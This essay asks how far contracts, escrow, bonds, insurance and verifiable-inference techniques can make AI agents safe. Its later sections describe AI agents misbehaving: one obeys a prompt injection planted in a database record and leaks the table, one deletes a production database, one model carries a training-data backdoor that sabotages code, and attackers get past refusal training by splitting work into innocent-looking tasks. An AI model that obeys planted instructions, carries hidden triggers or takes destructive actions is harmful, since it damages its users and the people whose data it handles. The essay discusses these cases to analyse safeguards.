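# What contracts, verification and insurance can and cannot replace in making AI safe

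## The claim that contracts and insurance could replace law and safety guarantees

Private assurance in the market for AI services means arrangements that let a buyer rely on a seller's promise without waiting for a regulator or a court. Some sellers offer proof that they ran the computation they charged for. Others leave the buyer's payment with a third party until the work arrives, or post a deposit that they forfeit if they break a stated promise. Insurers have begun to cover losses that AI systems cause. Much of the recent design work concerns AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that call other software to do things like edit files, send emails and make payments.

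Some people who build or promote these arrangements say that private assurance could replace courts, regulators, or guarantees that the system behaves correctly. It could replace courts by settling disputes automatically, and regulators if insurers set safety standards and hold their customers to them. The argument for replacing guarantees is that a customer who is paid for every failure need not care much how often failures happen.

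### The parties, and an example

The developer trains the model. The agent provider builds that model into a product, runs it and sells it (one company may be both developer and provider). The customer buys the product, and the insurer pays for certain losses in return for a premium. A third party is anyone the system affects who has no contract with its provider or its user.

In an invented example, a firm pays a provider $2,000 for an agent to move its customer database to a new system. The provider puts up a $20,000 bond, which the firm collects if the provider breaks the agreed terms. Four things might then happen.

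- Case A: nothing arrives.
- Case B: the database arrives, but some of the records are wrong.
- Case C: every record is right, but along the way the agent also sends some of them to a stranger.
- Case D: the agent does exactly what the firm ordered, and the firm uses the data to defraud its own customers.

In A and B the loss falls on the firm. In C it also falls on the people whose details leaked, and in D the firm gains while its customers lose. Those customers are hard to classify because they deal with the firm, and perhaps have a claim against it, but they have no contract with the provider and the bond is not for them. A bank that refunds them after the fraud is fully a third party.

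The example is plausible. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. The chief executive publicly promised the affected user a refund, but Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that this depended on his goodwill. Such cases can also involve more parties. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, that when agents from different organisations deal with each other, failures can emerge that no single organisation's controls can reach.

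### What each tool does

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. It sets the work, the price and the remedy if the work goes wrong. In general, it binds and protects only its parties. The seller often writes the remedy. OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, subject to exceptions, according to Hua and colleagues. If the database provider used a similar cap and had sold the firm only this job, the firm could recover at most $2,000, however much damage the agent did.

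A financial commitment is money that a party puts at risk to back a promise. In escrow, a third party or a program holds the customer's payment and releases it only when stated conditions are met, so in case A the firm gets its $2,000 back. A bond or stake is the provider's own money, which the provider loses if someone establishes a breach. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists the older practices it draws on: construction contractors post performance bonds, online marketplaces hold a buyer's payment in case the seller never delivers, and crypto lenders demand collateral. AI vendors mostly add automation. A smart contract, a program on a shared ledger that holds funds and moves them when coded conditions are met, can release an escrow payment or seize a stake automatically. The automatic forfeiture of a stake is called slashing.

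Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to other people, whereas first-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses. The underwriter, who prices and accepts the risk, starts from the expected loss. If one migration in a hundred went wrong and left the provider owing $50,000, the fair premium for a single job would be $500, and the underwriter would charge more to pay for its capital, administration and profit. Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a provider that expects someone else to pay has less reason to take care. Insurers try to reduce this risk by requiring safety standards, auditing their customers, charging careless ones more and refusing some claims. Insurance scholars have long disagreed about whether these measures only repair the harm that insurance does to incentives or make firms more careful than they would be without insurance.

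Tort law requires people to compensate those they have wrongfully harmed, whether or not they had a contract. In case C, the people in the leaked database might use it to sue the provider. Under a negligence rule, they would have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the provider would owe them compensation for the harm however careful it had been. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has less than the court awards. Liability beyond its assets gives such a defendant no extra reason to be careful, because it cannot lose more than it has.

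Regulation consists of public rules that apply before anyone has been hurt, with an agency to enforce them. One AI example is California's SB 53, from 2025, which requires certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as CBS News reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Regulation and private assurance can overlap, though. On September 9, 2026, the state's governor signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which govern who may audit AI systems. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors will have to register, but no developer has to buy an audit to do business in the state. Buying one may help reduce a developer's legal liability.

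### Four jobs

Together these tools prevent harm, detect it, compensate for it, and decide who was at fault. People can easily mistake success at one of these jobs for success at another. Suppose that in case C the firm discovers the leak and collects the $20,000. This detects the harm and compensates the firm, but the stranger still has the records, and the people they describe get none of that money. The bond could prevent a leak only if the fear of losing it made the provider more careful beforehand, and in this case it evidently did not make the provider careful enough.

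It is obvious who was at fault in case A. In case B the provider may reply that the firm's old records were already faulty, and in case C that an employee of the firm told the agent to send the file. Someone then has to hear both sides. A program that holds the bond can settle the dispute only if the data it receives already contains the answer.

Regulators work mainly on prevention and detection. Their fines normally go to the state, so the victims of a regulated firm still need another way to get compensated. Courts applying tort law compensate victims and assign fault, and they prevent harm to the extent that people expect to be sued. Technical verification on its own only detects problems.

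### The eight premises

Anyone who holds that private assurance makes regulation, courts and safety guarantees unnecessary needs something like the following to be true.

1. An outsider can verify that the provider ran the computation it promised. Any method for doing this counts as verifiable inference. One of them is re-execution, which means running a recorded computation again, on the same model and input, to see whether the same output comes out.
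2. A computation run as promised is correct, safe behaviour. In case C the provider may have run exactly the model it advertised.
3. The parties can write what they want as terms, and someone can check the result against them. "Every old record appears exactly once in the new database" is easy to check. "Treat our customers' data with care" is much harder.
4. The money at risk is enough to deter a breach and to compensate for one. The $20,000 bond is ten times the fee, but the cost of a leak has nothing to do with the fee.
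5. Disputes settle themselves, with no court standing behind the settlement.
6. Everyone harmed is covered, including people who signed nothing.
7. Insurers will price and police the risk that remains, and will not simply decline to cover it.
8. Payment after harm can stand in for rules before it, even where the harm is too large for anyone to pay for or of a kind that money does not repair.

These premises are not equally important, and some could hold even if others fail. An insurer can pay a claim without anyone having re-run a model, so the seventh premise could hold even if the first fails. But where a premise fails, anyone arguing that private tools can replace law and safety guarantees has to say what else will do that job. If the answer is a court or a regulator, the argument for replacement fails. Arguing only that private tools *help* requires much less, and Case A alone is a decent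 argument for escrow.

### Who holds the claim

The strongest claims are about replacing courts, and they come from companies that sell the alternative. GenLayer, in *Building Trust Infrastructure for The AI Age*, describes a digital court in which AI models reach a consensus on disputes within seconds, with no lawyers and no outside service supplying facts. It puts the average wait in an ordinary court at 344 days and the minimum cost at $100,000, without giving a source for either figure, and says AI agents cannot use such courts. BNB Chain, in *The Missing Trust Layer for the Agent Economy*, makes a similar case for escrow held by a smart contract, which it says gives both sides certainty without third-party enforcement. Outside these companies, Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, also finds the courts too slow for the pace of the technology.

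The claim about regulators has an older and more careful literature. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue examined whether insurance could substitute for government regulation of safety. They argue, as they do in a shorter version for the Cato Institute, *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, that courts see only the evidence litigants bring them, and that agencies often inspect a small sample of the conduct they regulate and are not paid by results. An insurer has to gather data on risk to set its premiums, and if it can find a cheap precaution and require it, it can cut its price and take customers from its rivals. Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that insurers can "replace or augment" government standard-setting, which allows for cases where insurers only supplement government standards. Courts would still administer simple rules on who is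 liable, since without some such rule a liability insurer would have nothing to insure.

Writers on AI have taken up the idea with varying degrees of caution. The newsletter AI Central, in *The coverage gap*, argues that insurers could regulate AI "faster than any government", because new policy wording takes effect at the next renewal and needs no legislature. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, goes about as far as any specialist in saying that the regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, "can be largely outsourced to the market". Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but finished the underlying research before joining and without its money. However, Trout also thinks insurance will govern AI badly unless public policy steers it, and suggests measures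 ranging from disclosure rules to compulsory cover and a government backstop for the largest losses. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, similarly praises insurance as one of the country's most effective safety regulators while asking Congress to prepare a federal backstop.

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, sits in between. A law professor, Weil would oblige AI developers to carry liability insurance, leave them fully liable, and keep public oversight for catastrophes too large for any insurer to pay. The rival Weil has in mind is the licensed private auditor whom the developer picks and pays, and who therefore has a reason to grade gently. (Weil wrote in July 2026 that California's SB 813, a scheme of this type, had failed; it became law in September.)

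Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt even the modest version of the claim. American officials and insurers once hoped that cyber insurance would spread good security practices through the economy faster than any regulator could, but in their view it mostly just covered losses. They expect the same of AI insurance, so they want mandatory reporting, audits and tests now.

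Hua and colleagues argue in *Quantifying Trust* that no training procedure can fully remove the possibility of failure, so technical safeguards offer only probabilities, while a customer with a lot to lose wants something enforceable. They propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of settlement rules that combines escrow, collateral and underwriting, and say it turns trust into an "enforceable product guarantee". This guarantee covers what happens if the product fails, and they do not present it as a promise that the product will work. They call their framework "complementary" to research on the models themselves, and say that such financial mechanisms in general settle who bears a failure but do not eliminate it.

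Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon (a different Hua) make similarly modest claims for verifiable agent insurance. In their scheme, a provider deposits money behind specific promises about what its agent will not do, and a user who proves a violation collects. They present this as a way to recover after an agent misbehaves, limit it to violations that a program can establish from the agent's recorded actions, and call it "only a first step towards truly accountable agents". A technical standard for agents that deal with strangers over Ethereum, a public blockchain, comes with a similar caveat. It provides for customer ratings, validators who re-run an agent's work with their own money at stake, and cryptographic proofs. But its drafters warn that although the protocol can prove that a registration file belongs to a given agent, it cannot cryptographically guarantee that the advertised capabilities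 work or are harmless.

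## What re-running an AI computation proves

When a customer uses a language model over the internet, nothing in the reply reveals which model wrote it, so a provider can save money without the customer knowing. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the common ways. A provider can switch to a smaller or older model when demand is high, store the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely than advertised, skip some of its layers, drop the early part of a long conversation, cut the amount of reasoning, or send back a stored answer to a similar question. An intruder on the server could also change the reply before it is sent. The firm that paid $2,000 for a database migration would probably not notice any of this, but Premise 1 is that an outsider could.

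### The claim to check

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position it computes a score for every token it knows, and a decoding policy turns the scores into a choice. The policy may always take the top token, or it may draw at random with higher-scoring tokens more likely, in which case the answer also depends on a random seed. Verifiable inference sets out to establish a claim of this form:

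*The weights with commitment C, run on prompt x under decoding policy D, give output y.*

The commitment C is a hash of the weights, meaning a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, makes the claim exact. The customer supplies a fresh random number n, and the seed is r = hash(n, C, hash(x), D). The claim is true if two conditions hold:

- Every token of y is the one that D selects, using r, from the scores the model computes for x followed by the earlier tokens of y.
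- No token before the last is a stop token, and the last one either is a stop token or brings y to the maximum length that D allows.

Each part of the claim rules out particular frauds. A cheaper or compressed model has different weights and therefore a different C. Since x is the whole sequence of tokens, the provider cannot drop the start of a conversation or slip in hidden instructions, as long as the customer can see that sequence. Since the seed depends on n, the provider cannot keep sampling answers until it gets one it prefers. (It could refuse to answer until the customer sends a more convenient n, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.) Without the second condition, a provider could cut answers short, because every beginning of a correct answer consists of correct tokens. Any later change to y breaks the first condition. The claim does not cover whether y is a good answer.

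### Running the job again

The most direct way to check the claim is to repeat the computation. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a service from Eigen Labs that works like this:

1. The customer signs a request that fixes the model, the software, the type of GPU, the driver version, the decoding policy and the seed.
2. The provider, which has posted a stake, runs the model.
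3. The provider encrypts the request and the output, posts them to a public data store, and signs a receipt that contains a hash of each.
4. A challenge period opens. Anyone may dispute the result, or ask a few randomly chosen verifiers to re-run the job as a cheap audit with no penalty attached.
5. If someone files a full challenge, the system draws a committee of verifiers, weighted by how much each has staked. Every member re-runs the job and votes on whether the new output equals the published one, byte for byte.
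6. If at least two-thirds of the votes are for a match, the result stands. Otherwise the provider forfeits its stake and the committee's majority output replaces the disputed one.

If nobody files a challenge, the result becomes final although nobody has checked it. The customer then has a signed receipt and the knowledge that someone could have re-run the job. Not checking every result keeps the scheme cheap, but it deters cheating only if people check often enough and the stake is large enough.

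Alves and colleagues write that a single honest re-run is enough to detect fraud. Punishing fraud requires a committee vote, and the provider needs two-thirds of the votes to keep its stake. Slightly more than a third of a committee could therefore make an honest provider lose its stake by voting falsely, so the design assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two-thirds of the verifiers' stake. Committee members may decrypt a customer's request only inside trusted hardware, meaning chips that hide a program's data even from the machine's owner, so the request's privacy depends on those chips working.

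An agent's work is harder to replay than the answer to a single question. Between calls to the model, the agent reads files, queries databases and visits websites, all of which may have changed by the time anyone disputes the result. The verifier has to give the model what the agent saw at the time, so somebody must have kept a record of it. A request in EigenAI can include hashes of outside documents and tool results for this purpose, but the hashes are optional.

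### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

Running a language model in a smart contract is impractical because every computer that maintains the blockchain would have to repeat the work. EigenAI avoids this by having a committee run the model. The alternative is a dispute game, in which the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step that is small enough for the contract to compute. The developers of AgentChain, a marketplace for AI computing jobs, describe such a game in the discussion thread on *ERC-8004*, the proposed Ethereum standard for agents that deal with strangers.

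Suppose the job took 4 billion steps. The provider divides them into eight equal stretches and publishes a hash of the machine's state at the end of each. The challenger, who has run the same job, points to the first hash that differs from its own. The two sides now agree on the state at the start of that 500-million-step stretch but disagree about the state at its end. They repeat the process on that stretch, and after eleven rounds only one step is left. The contract performs that step itself, starting from the state both sides accept, which shows who was right. In AgentChain the loser forfeits its bond, and the winner collects both bonds and the escrowed payment.

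A job of N steps with k branches takes log N to the base k rounds, rounded up. With eight branches, a job of 4 billion steps takes eleven rounds, because the base-8 logarithm of 4 billion is about 10.6. With two branches it would take 32, although each round would require fewer hashes. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the size of the job. A model with 32 billion parameters does very roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, unless it is built to use only some of them at a time. An answer of 1,000 tokens would therefore take about 32 trillion steps, and the game would need fifteen rounds with eight branches.

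The dispute game needs only one honest challenger, not an honest majority of verifiers, provided the challenger notices the problem in time. AgentChain allows 24 hours for this, or up to 48 when the network is congested. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without a blockchain, in which the customer sends the same query to two servers and can find out which is right if at least one is honest.

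All of this assumes that an honest challenger's hashes would match those of an honest provider. By default they often would not.

### Why honest runs can disagree

Models mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a sum among many parallel threads, and the order in which it combines the partial sums can vary with the chip, the software library and the other requests the server is handling. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can change which one the model picks, and as Solberg points out, one changed token changes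 everything after it.

Alves and colleagues deal with this by forcing every run to be identical. They fix the order of additions, pin the exact software versions, and require verifiers to use the same type of GPU as the provider. In their test, two separate machines with Nvidia H100 chips ran 1,000 prompts, and the hash of prompt, scores and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs. Their description of the test does not give the size of the model. The rewritten matrix routines kept 95–98% of the standard throughput.

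When the team compared an H100 with an A100, an older Nvidia chip, none of the hashes matched, even though the scores differed by only about 0.0000001. Because the hash includes the scores, the written answers may well have been the same. But an exact comparison cannot distinguish a cheat from an honest verifier with the wrong GPU. Defective memory also prevented matches until they turned on error correction. Anyone who wants to use a re-run as evidence in a lawsuit two years later will have to find the same kind of chip and the same driver.

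The other answer is to accept small differences. Solberg cites an existing method, TOPLOC, which fingerprints intermediate values of the computation so that a verifier who has the model can check them approximately. Song also tolerates small differences, but requires the provider to prove cryptographically that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within rounding error. By default, the system accepts a response even if just under half of the work (measured by the computation required) was bad, or just under half of the tokens broke the sampling rule.

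Song justifies such a loose threshold on the grounds that real cost-cutting tends to be coarse. A provider that sends a request to a cheaper model, for example, makes every piece of the computation wrong. If half the pieces are wrong, each random check has an even chance of hitting one, and the chance that 105 checks all miss is 1 in 2^105. A provider that tried 2^64 times would still have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of escaping detection. A proof needs three groups of 105 checks, or 315 in total. Lowering the threshold to 10% would raise the total to 2,073 and make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

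This seems fine for catching a provider that wants to save on electricity. It is much too loose to catch an intruder who changes one account number in a payment instruction, and Song states that the guarantee does not cover small tampering with the output.

### Proofs in place of a re-run

With a cryptographic proof, the provider does extra computation to produce a file, which the customer's computer checks. The customer needs neither the weights nor a GPU, and there is no challenge period. Until recently, the extra computation was too much to be practical. According to Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem*, the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one query to Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

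Anchuri and colleagues cut the time to milliseconds by checking much less of the computation. The server commits to its execution trace, a list of every intermediate value. The client picks one unit in the output layer, checks that its value follows from the committed weights and the values feeding into it, then moves to one of those inputs at random and repeats the check until it reaches the prompt. Checking isolated units at random did not work, because two models given the same input tend to differ only in the late layers. In experiments with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the test always caught a model that behaved very differently, and all the forgeries the researchers tried failed.

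That is evidence only about the forgeries they tried, and someone may think of a better one. The formal guarantee also covers only models that behave substantially differently from the promised one. A compressed copy of the promised model, probably the most tempting substitute for a provider, may behave too similarly to be covered.

Sable, which Solberg built at the company MoonMath.ai, checks every step. It turns the whole computation into equations between integers, and if even one is false, the proof almost certainly fails. The main drawback is that the provider has to serve an integer version of the model, with fully specified rounding, because floating-point inference has no single right answer to prove. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the integer version picks the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two newer Qwen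 models score within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so most customers may not mind the loss. Still, the proof is about a slightly different model from the one that the developer released and others evaluated.

Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. If the migration agent made 1,000 such requests, proving them all would cost about $64, which is affordable on a $2,000 job, but it would take one GPU an inconvenient 26 hours or so.

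Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model tested so far, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 proves about 110 tokens per second. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). A talk at the *AViD Workshop 2026* described the same trend across several research groups.

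FlashProve has severe limits, though. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than an agent needs, and does not cover random sampling. Like Sable, it proves an integer version of the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched that version's top choice at every position, so a provider could not simply attach these proofs to the replies it already sends. By default a proof covers only one token of the reply, though there is an option to check them all under a looser rule. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, adds that if a provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as a shorter reply.

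The checking software may also contain errors. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. But Help Net Security notes that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs are separate, and the team does not promise that they agree.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs a program in isolation. The chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer who checks the signature learns which program ran, and if that program checks its weights against C, the customer also learns which model ran. The model runs as usual and nobody has to compute a proof, so this is the easiest method to use with a large model.

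The customer has to trust the chip maker instead. According to Song, that includes trusting the maker's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. The method also works only on chips that support it, which Song says excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic describes trusted hardware mainly as a way to protect its model weights and its users' data, but the same hardware can also be used to prove which model answered.

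| Method | What the customer must trust | Reported cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact re-run (Alves and colleagues) | Same GPU type and software; two-thirds of the verifiers' stake; trusted hardware for private data | Close to normal, plus one full run per verifier in a dispute | Not given |
| Random path checks (Anchuri and colleagues) | That no cheat finds a better forgery than those tested | Milliseconds of proving | 7 billion parameters |
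| Sable (Solberg) | Cryptographic assumptions; a correct published C | 41–50 times the original computation; 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 32 billion |
| FlashProve (Help Net Security) | Cryptographic assumptions; a correct published C; that the code matches the verified protocol | 72–94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use per token |
| Trusted hardware (Song) | The chip maker's keys, firmware and side-channel protection | No proof to compute | Limited by the machine |

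The multiples for Sable and FlashProve are not comparable because each team measured against a different baseline. Solberg used the serving engine built for Sable's integer model, while Anthropic used prompt processing in vLLM, a fast and widely used engine.

### Closed models

Re-execution works best when the model is public. A verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, and Song points out that the customer of a closed model has none of them. Path checks reveal some of the model's internal values, and anyone who collected about 19,000 Sable proofs could reconstruct the entire model. FlashProve hides the weights, although Infobae reports that proof times might leak information about them. It is a research prototype, and Ticong found no announced plan to use it in Anthropic's commercial services. For closed models, premise 1 currently depends on trusted hardware or on proofs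 that are not ready for ordinary use.

Another difficulty is obtaining C, which Solberg insists must never come from the server. Anyone can download an open model's weights and compute C, but only the developer can compute it for a closed model. In that case, a proof shows that the same model answered today as yesterday, but not that it is the advertised model.

Someone else has to connect C to something the customer cares about. An independent evaluator could test the model behind C and publish the results, and customers could then check that they are getting the tested model. Anthropic suggests this use and, according to Infobae, also has in mind regulators that allow companies to serve only approved models. In both cases verification would support outside oversight.

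### A public registry for results

Once someone has checked a computation, other people need a way to find out. Ethereum's ERC-8004 has a validation registry for this. An AI agent's owner submits a request that names a validator and points to the inputs and outputs. The validator replies with a score from 0 to 100, can attach evidence, and can update the score later. The registry stores the score, the validator's address and the time, and other smart contracts can read them. For example, an escrow contract could release a payment when the score reaches 100.

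The registry checks nothing itself. A score of 100 might come from a full re-run or from a validator that did almost no checking. The standard leaves payment and slashing to whoever runs the validation. The agent's owner also picks the validator, and Weil sees the same weakness in auditors hired by AI developers. Customers can protect themselves to some extent by counting only scores from validators they know.

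The validation registry seems to be at an early stage. In posts up to mid-2026 in the *ERC-8004* thread, one team describes working payment software that relies on the standard's identity and reputation records for agents. AgentChain has connected its dispute game to the validation registry, but on a test network, Base Sepolia, where its developers report submitting a test request. They also asked whether the standard expects an immediate answer, since a dispute game can take hours.

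## Why a computation run as promised can still be wrong, harmful or misused

Suppose a score of 100 in that registry does mean a full re-run in which every byte matched. Premise 2 is that a job which passes such a check also gives the right result and does no harm. The word "correct" can mislead here, because Alves and colleagues call an output correct if it is the unique result of running the declared model on the declared request. By that definition, an agent's output can be correct even if it empties the wrong bank account, provided that a second run would produce the same output.

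Execution is *faithful* if the stated model produced the stated output from the stated input. An output is *correct* if it is true or does what the customer wanted. Conduct is *safe* if nothing the system does, including through other software, wrongs anyone. Any of these properties can hold without the others. For example, a provider that secretly switches to a cheaper model will often still give the right answer, and in case C the new database was correct but the agent had leaked part of it.

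### One run and every run

The proved statement is y = F(W, x, r), where F is the function that the model's software computes with the weights W. The customer wants R(x, y), which means that y is an acceptable answer to x. To conclude this from the proof, the customer also needs to know that R(x, F(W, x, r)) holds, either for this x and r or for all of them. For most of what people ask of a language model, nobody can write R down exactly, let alone prove that R(x, F(W, x, r)) holds.

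*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) uses mathematical logic to distinguish safety from provability. A Σ₁ claim is that something exists, such as a proof, and one example settles it. The claim that a program is safe is Π₁, meaning it covers every case, so no number of good runs can establish it. According to the paper, even a proof of safety depends on conditions that the proof itself does not establish, such as that the program checking it is sound and that the mathematical definition of "safe" captures what people mean by the word. A proof of inference establishes far less, because it covers only a single run.

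Suppose, for illustration, that the promised model is right 98% of the time on some task, a cheaper one is right 90% of the time, and the customer thinks there is a 5% chance that the provider has switched to the cheaper one. Without verification, the customer should expect a right answer 97.6% of the time (0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 90%). A perfect proof that the promised model ran raises that to 98%. The other 2% of answers are the promised model's own mistakes, and each comes with a valid proof.

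### A false answer, reproduced exactly

Case B could happen if the firm's old database writes dates with the day first and the agent reads 03/04/2021 as March 4 instead of April 3. The agent makes this mistake in thousands of records. The firm suspects that the provider used a cheap model and files a challenge. Every committee member re-runs the job, gets March 4, and votes that the results match, so the provider keeps its stake. In a dispute game like AgentChain's, the firm would also lose its bond.

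Alves and colleagues reported 10,000 matching runs, which is good evidence that their system gives repeatable answers. It is not evidence that the answers are true, because false answers would have matched too.

Re-execution is also a poor substitute for a second opinion, because it fixes the model, the input and the seed so that the result cannot differ. The firm would learn more by asking a different model, or the same model with several new seeds, and looking at the records where the answers disagree.

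Some systems can prove a little more than faithful execution. Song's system can also prove that the output fits a format fixed in advance. This would assure the firm that every date in the new database is well formed, but not that a date such as March 4 is correct.

### A flaw in the weights

Suppose someone slips examples into a model's training data so that the finished model writes sound code, except that when a project mentions one particular company, it leaves a weakness an attacker can use. The developer doesn't know this and honestly publishes C, the fingerprint of the weights. Every proof the company checks will be valid, including the proofs for the sabotaged code, because C can be used to check whether the weights have changed but not what they do. Anchuri and colleagues say openly that their work concerns inference "from an already correctly trained model".

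Flaws can be accidental. A model that handles accented letters badly might garble the same customers' names on every run, even though each run has a valid proof.

A provider can also put the flaw in the hidden instructions that it adds before each conversation. Song's public identifier commits the provider to these instructions as well as to the weights, so the provider cannot change them without changing the identifier. A customer can therefore tell that the instructions are the same as yesterday's, but nobody outside the company learns what they are. The threat model explicitly allows for a provider that commits to a malicious configuration.

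### Instructions planted in the input

A language model reads its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in the material, which is known as prompt injection. In case C, one of the people in the firm's database might have typed a sentence into the address field of his own record telling any AI that reads it to email him the whole table. The agent reads the record and sends the table. If a verifier re-runs the job on the recorded input, the model obeys the sentence every time. The proof is valid because the provider ran the right model on x, which included the sentence.

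Song states that the system does not guarantee that external tool outputs are true. The design does help a little by dividing the input into typed segments, such as ordinary text and tool results, and accepting the special markers that structure a conversation only from segments reserved for them. A web page therefore cannot forge the marker that opens a message from the provider, but it can still contain a request in ordinary text, and the model might comply.

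Developers in the *ERC-8004* discussion describe another partial remedy, a scheme called WYRIWE, which records hashes of the raw input, the filter that cleaned it, and the cleaned text that reached the model. With those hashes and the stored text, an investigator could later find the planted sentence and establish that the filter had let it through. One of these developers notes that the scheme shows what the model was given, but not which model processed it.

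### Actions that nobody can replay

A model outputs text, so when an agent pays an invoice, the model writes a request and another program passes it to the bank. Suppose the bank makes a $4,000 payment but its confirmation gets lost. The agent reads an error message and tries again, and the supplier receives $8,000. A verifier can re-run both calls to the model, using the stored error message, and both outputs will match the originals, because this model tries again when it reads that message. The verifier cannot repeat the payments, so the re-run shows that the model requested $4,000 twice, but finding out how much money moved requires checking with the bank.

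Alves and colleagues argue that verifiable inference is most valuable where an agent's output triggers an irreversible action. Their remedy, replacing a false result after a challenge, works for a ruling that nobody has acted on yet, such as the outcome of a bet, but it cannot restore a deleted file or take back an email that someone has read. The customer could hold every action until the challenge period ends, but an agent that waits a day before sending each email would be of little use.

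One team in the *ERC-8004* thread instead has its agent stop before transferring any money and wait for a person to sign. This is probably the better safeguard in most cases, and it works just as well on an unverified model.

### When both parties are satisfied

In case D the firm wants the migrated data to defraud its own customers. The agent moves every record correctly and leaks nothing. The escrow contract releases the $2,000 because the database arrived. The firm does not claim the bond, because the provider kept all its promises. It has no reason to challenge the computation, and if a stranger did, the outputs would match. If the firm rates the agent, it will presumably give it full marks. The provider gets its fee and a better reputation, so the agent will rank near the top when other fraudsters look for a reliable one.

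In the other cases, someone with a contract loses something and complains, and escrow, bonds and re-execution are all set up to respond to that complaint. In case D, the losers are the firm's customers and the bank that refunds them. They may never learn that an AI agent was involved in the fraud, and they cannot see the records that would show this. Whether they have a legal claim against the provider is a hard question of liability law.

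In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers pretended to be testing defences for a legitimate security company, and split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent. The service did the work they asked for. Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity itself, banned the accounts and notified organisations that the group had targeted. Even if every reply had come with a valid proof that Anthropic was running the model it advertised, the organisations would have been no safer.

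### What does limit misuse

The cheapest of a provider's other defences against misuse is a set of acceptable-use terms, in which the customer promises not to use the service for things like fraud or hacking. The terms give the provider clear grounds to close an account, and perhaps to sue. They do little to stop someone who signs up intending to break them, and an intruder using a stolen account never agreed to them. Only the provider can enforce the terms, and a breach usually costs it nothing. In case D, the provider would have to look for a breach by a paying customer, and would lose that customer's business if it found one and closed the account.

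Providers can use account checks to establish who a customer is before granting access. These checks keep out people the provider already knows to be dangerous, make it harder for banned users to return, and give investigators a name. A state intelligence service can probably get past them with a front company. Providers can also restrict their most capable models to a few vetted customers. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in early 2026 because it might help people carry out cyberattacks.

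Refusal training teaches the model to turn down harmful requests. It is the only one of these defences in the weights, so it is the only one a proof of inference covers. But a proof that the promised model produced a reply is equally valid whether the reply is a refusal or working malware. Refusal training also fails when a harmful request looks legitimate, which is how the 2025 attackers got past it. Many providers add separate filter models that screen requests and replies. Song leaves these external classifiers out of the first version of the system, but says a provider could cover them by committing to each as a separate model. Until then, a provider could switch off its filters and every proof would still pass.

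Re-execution provides none of these defences. A provider could accept anonymous customers, impose no terms and serve a model that refuses no requests, and still attach to every reply a valid proof that the computation ran as promised.

### What a private run hides

Verification often comes with encryption, because customers such as hospitals and law firms do not want strangers re-running their confidential requests. Anthropic describes one version, confidential inference, as a way to process encrypted data and show that only servers proven trustworthy can read it.

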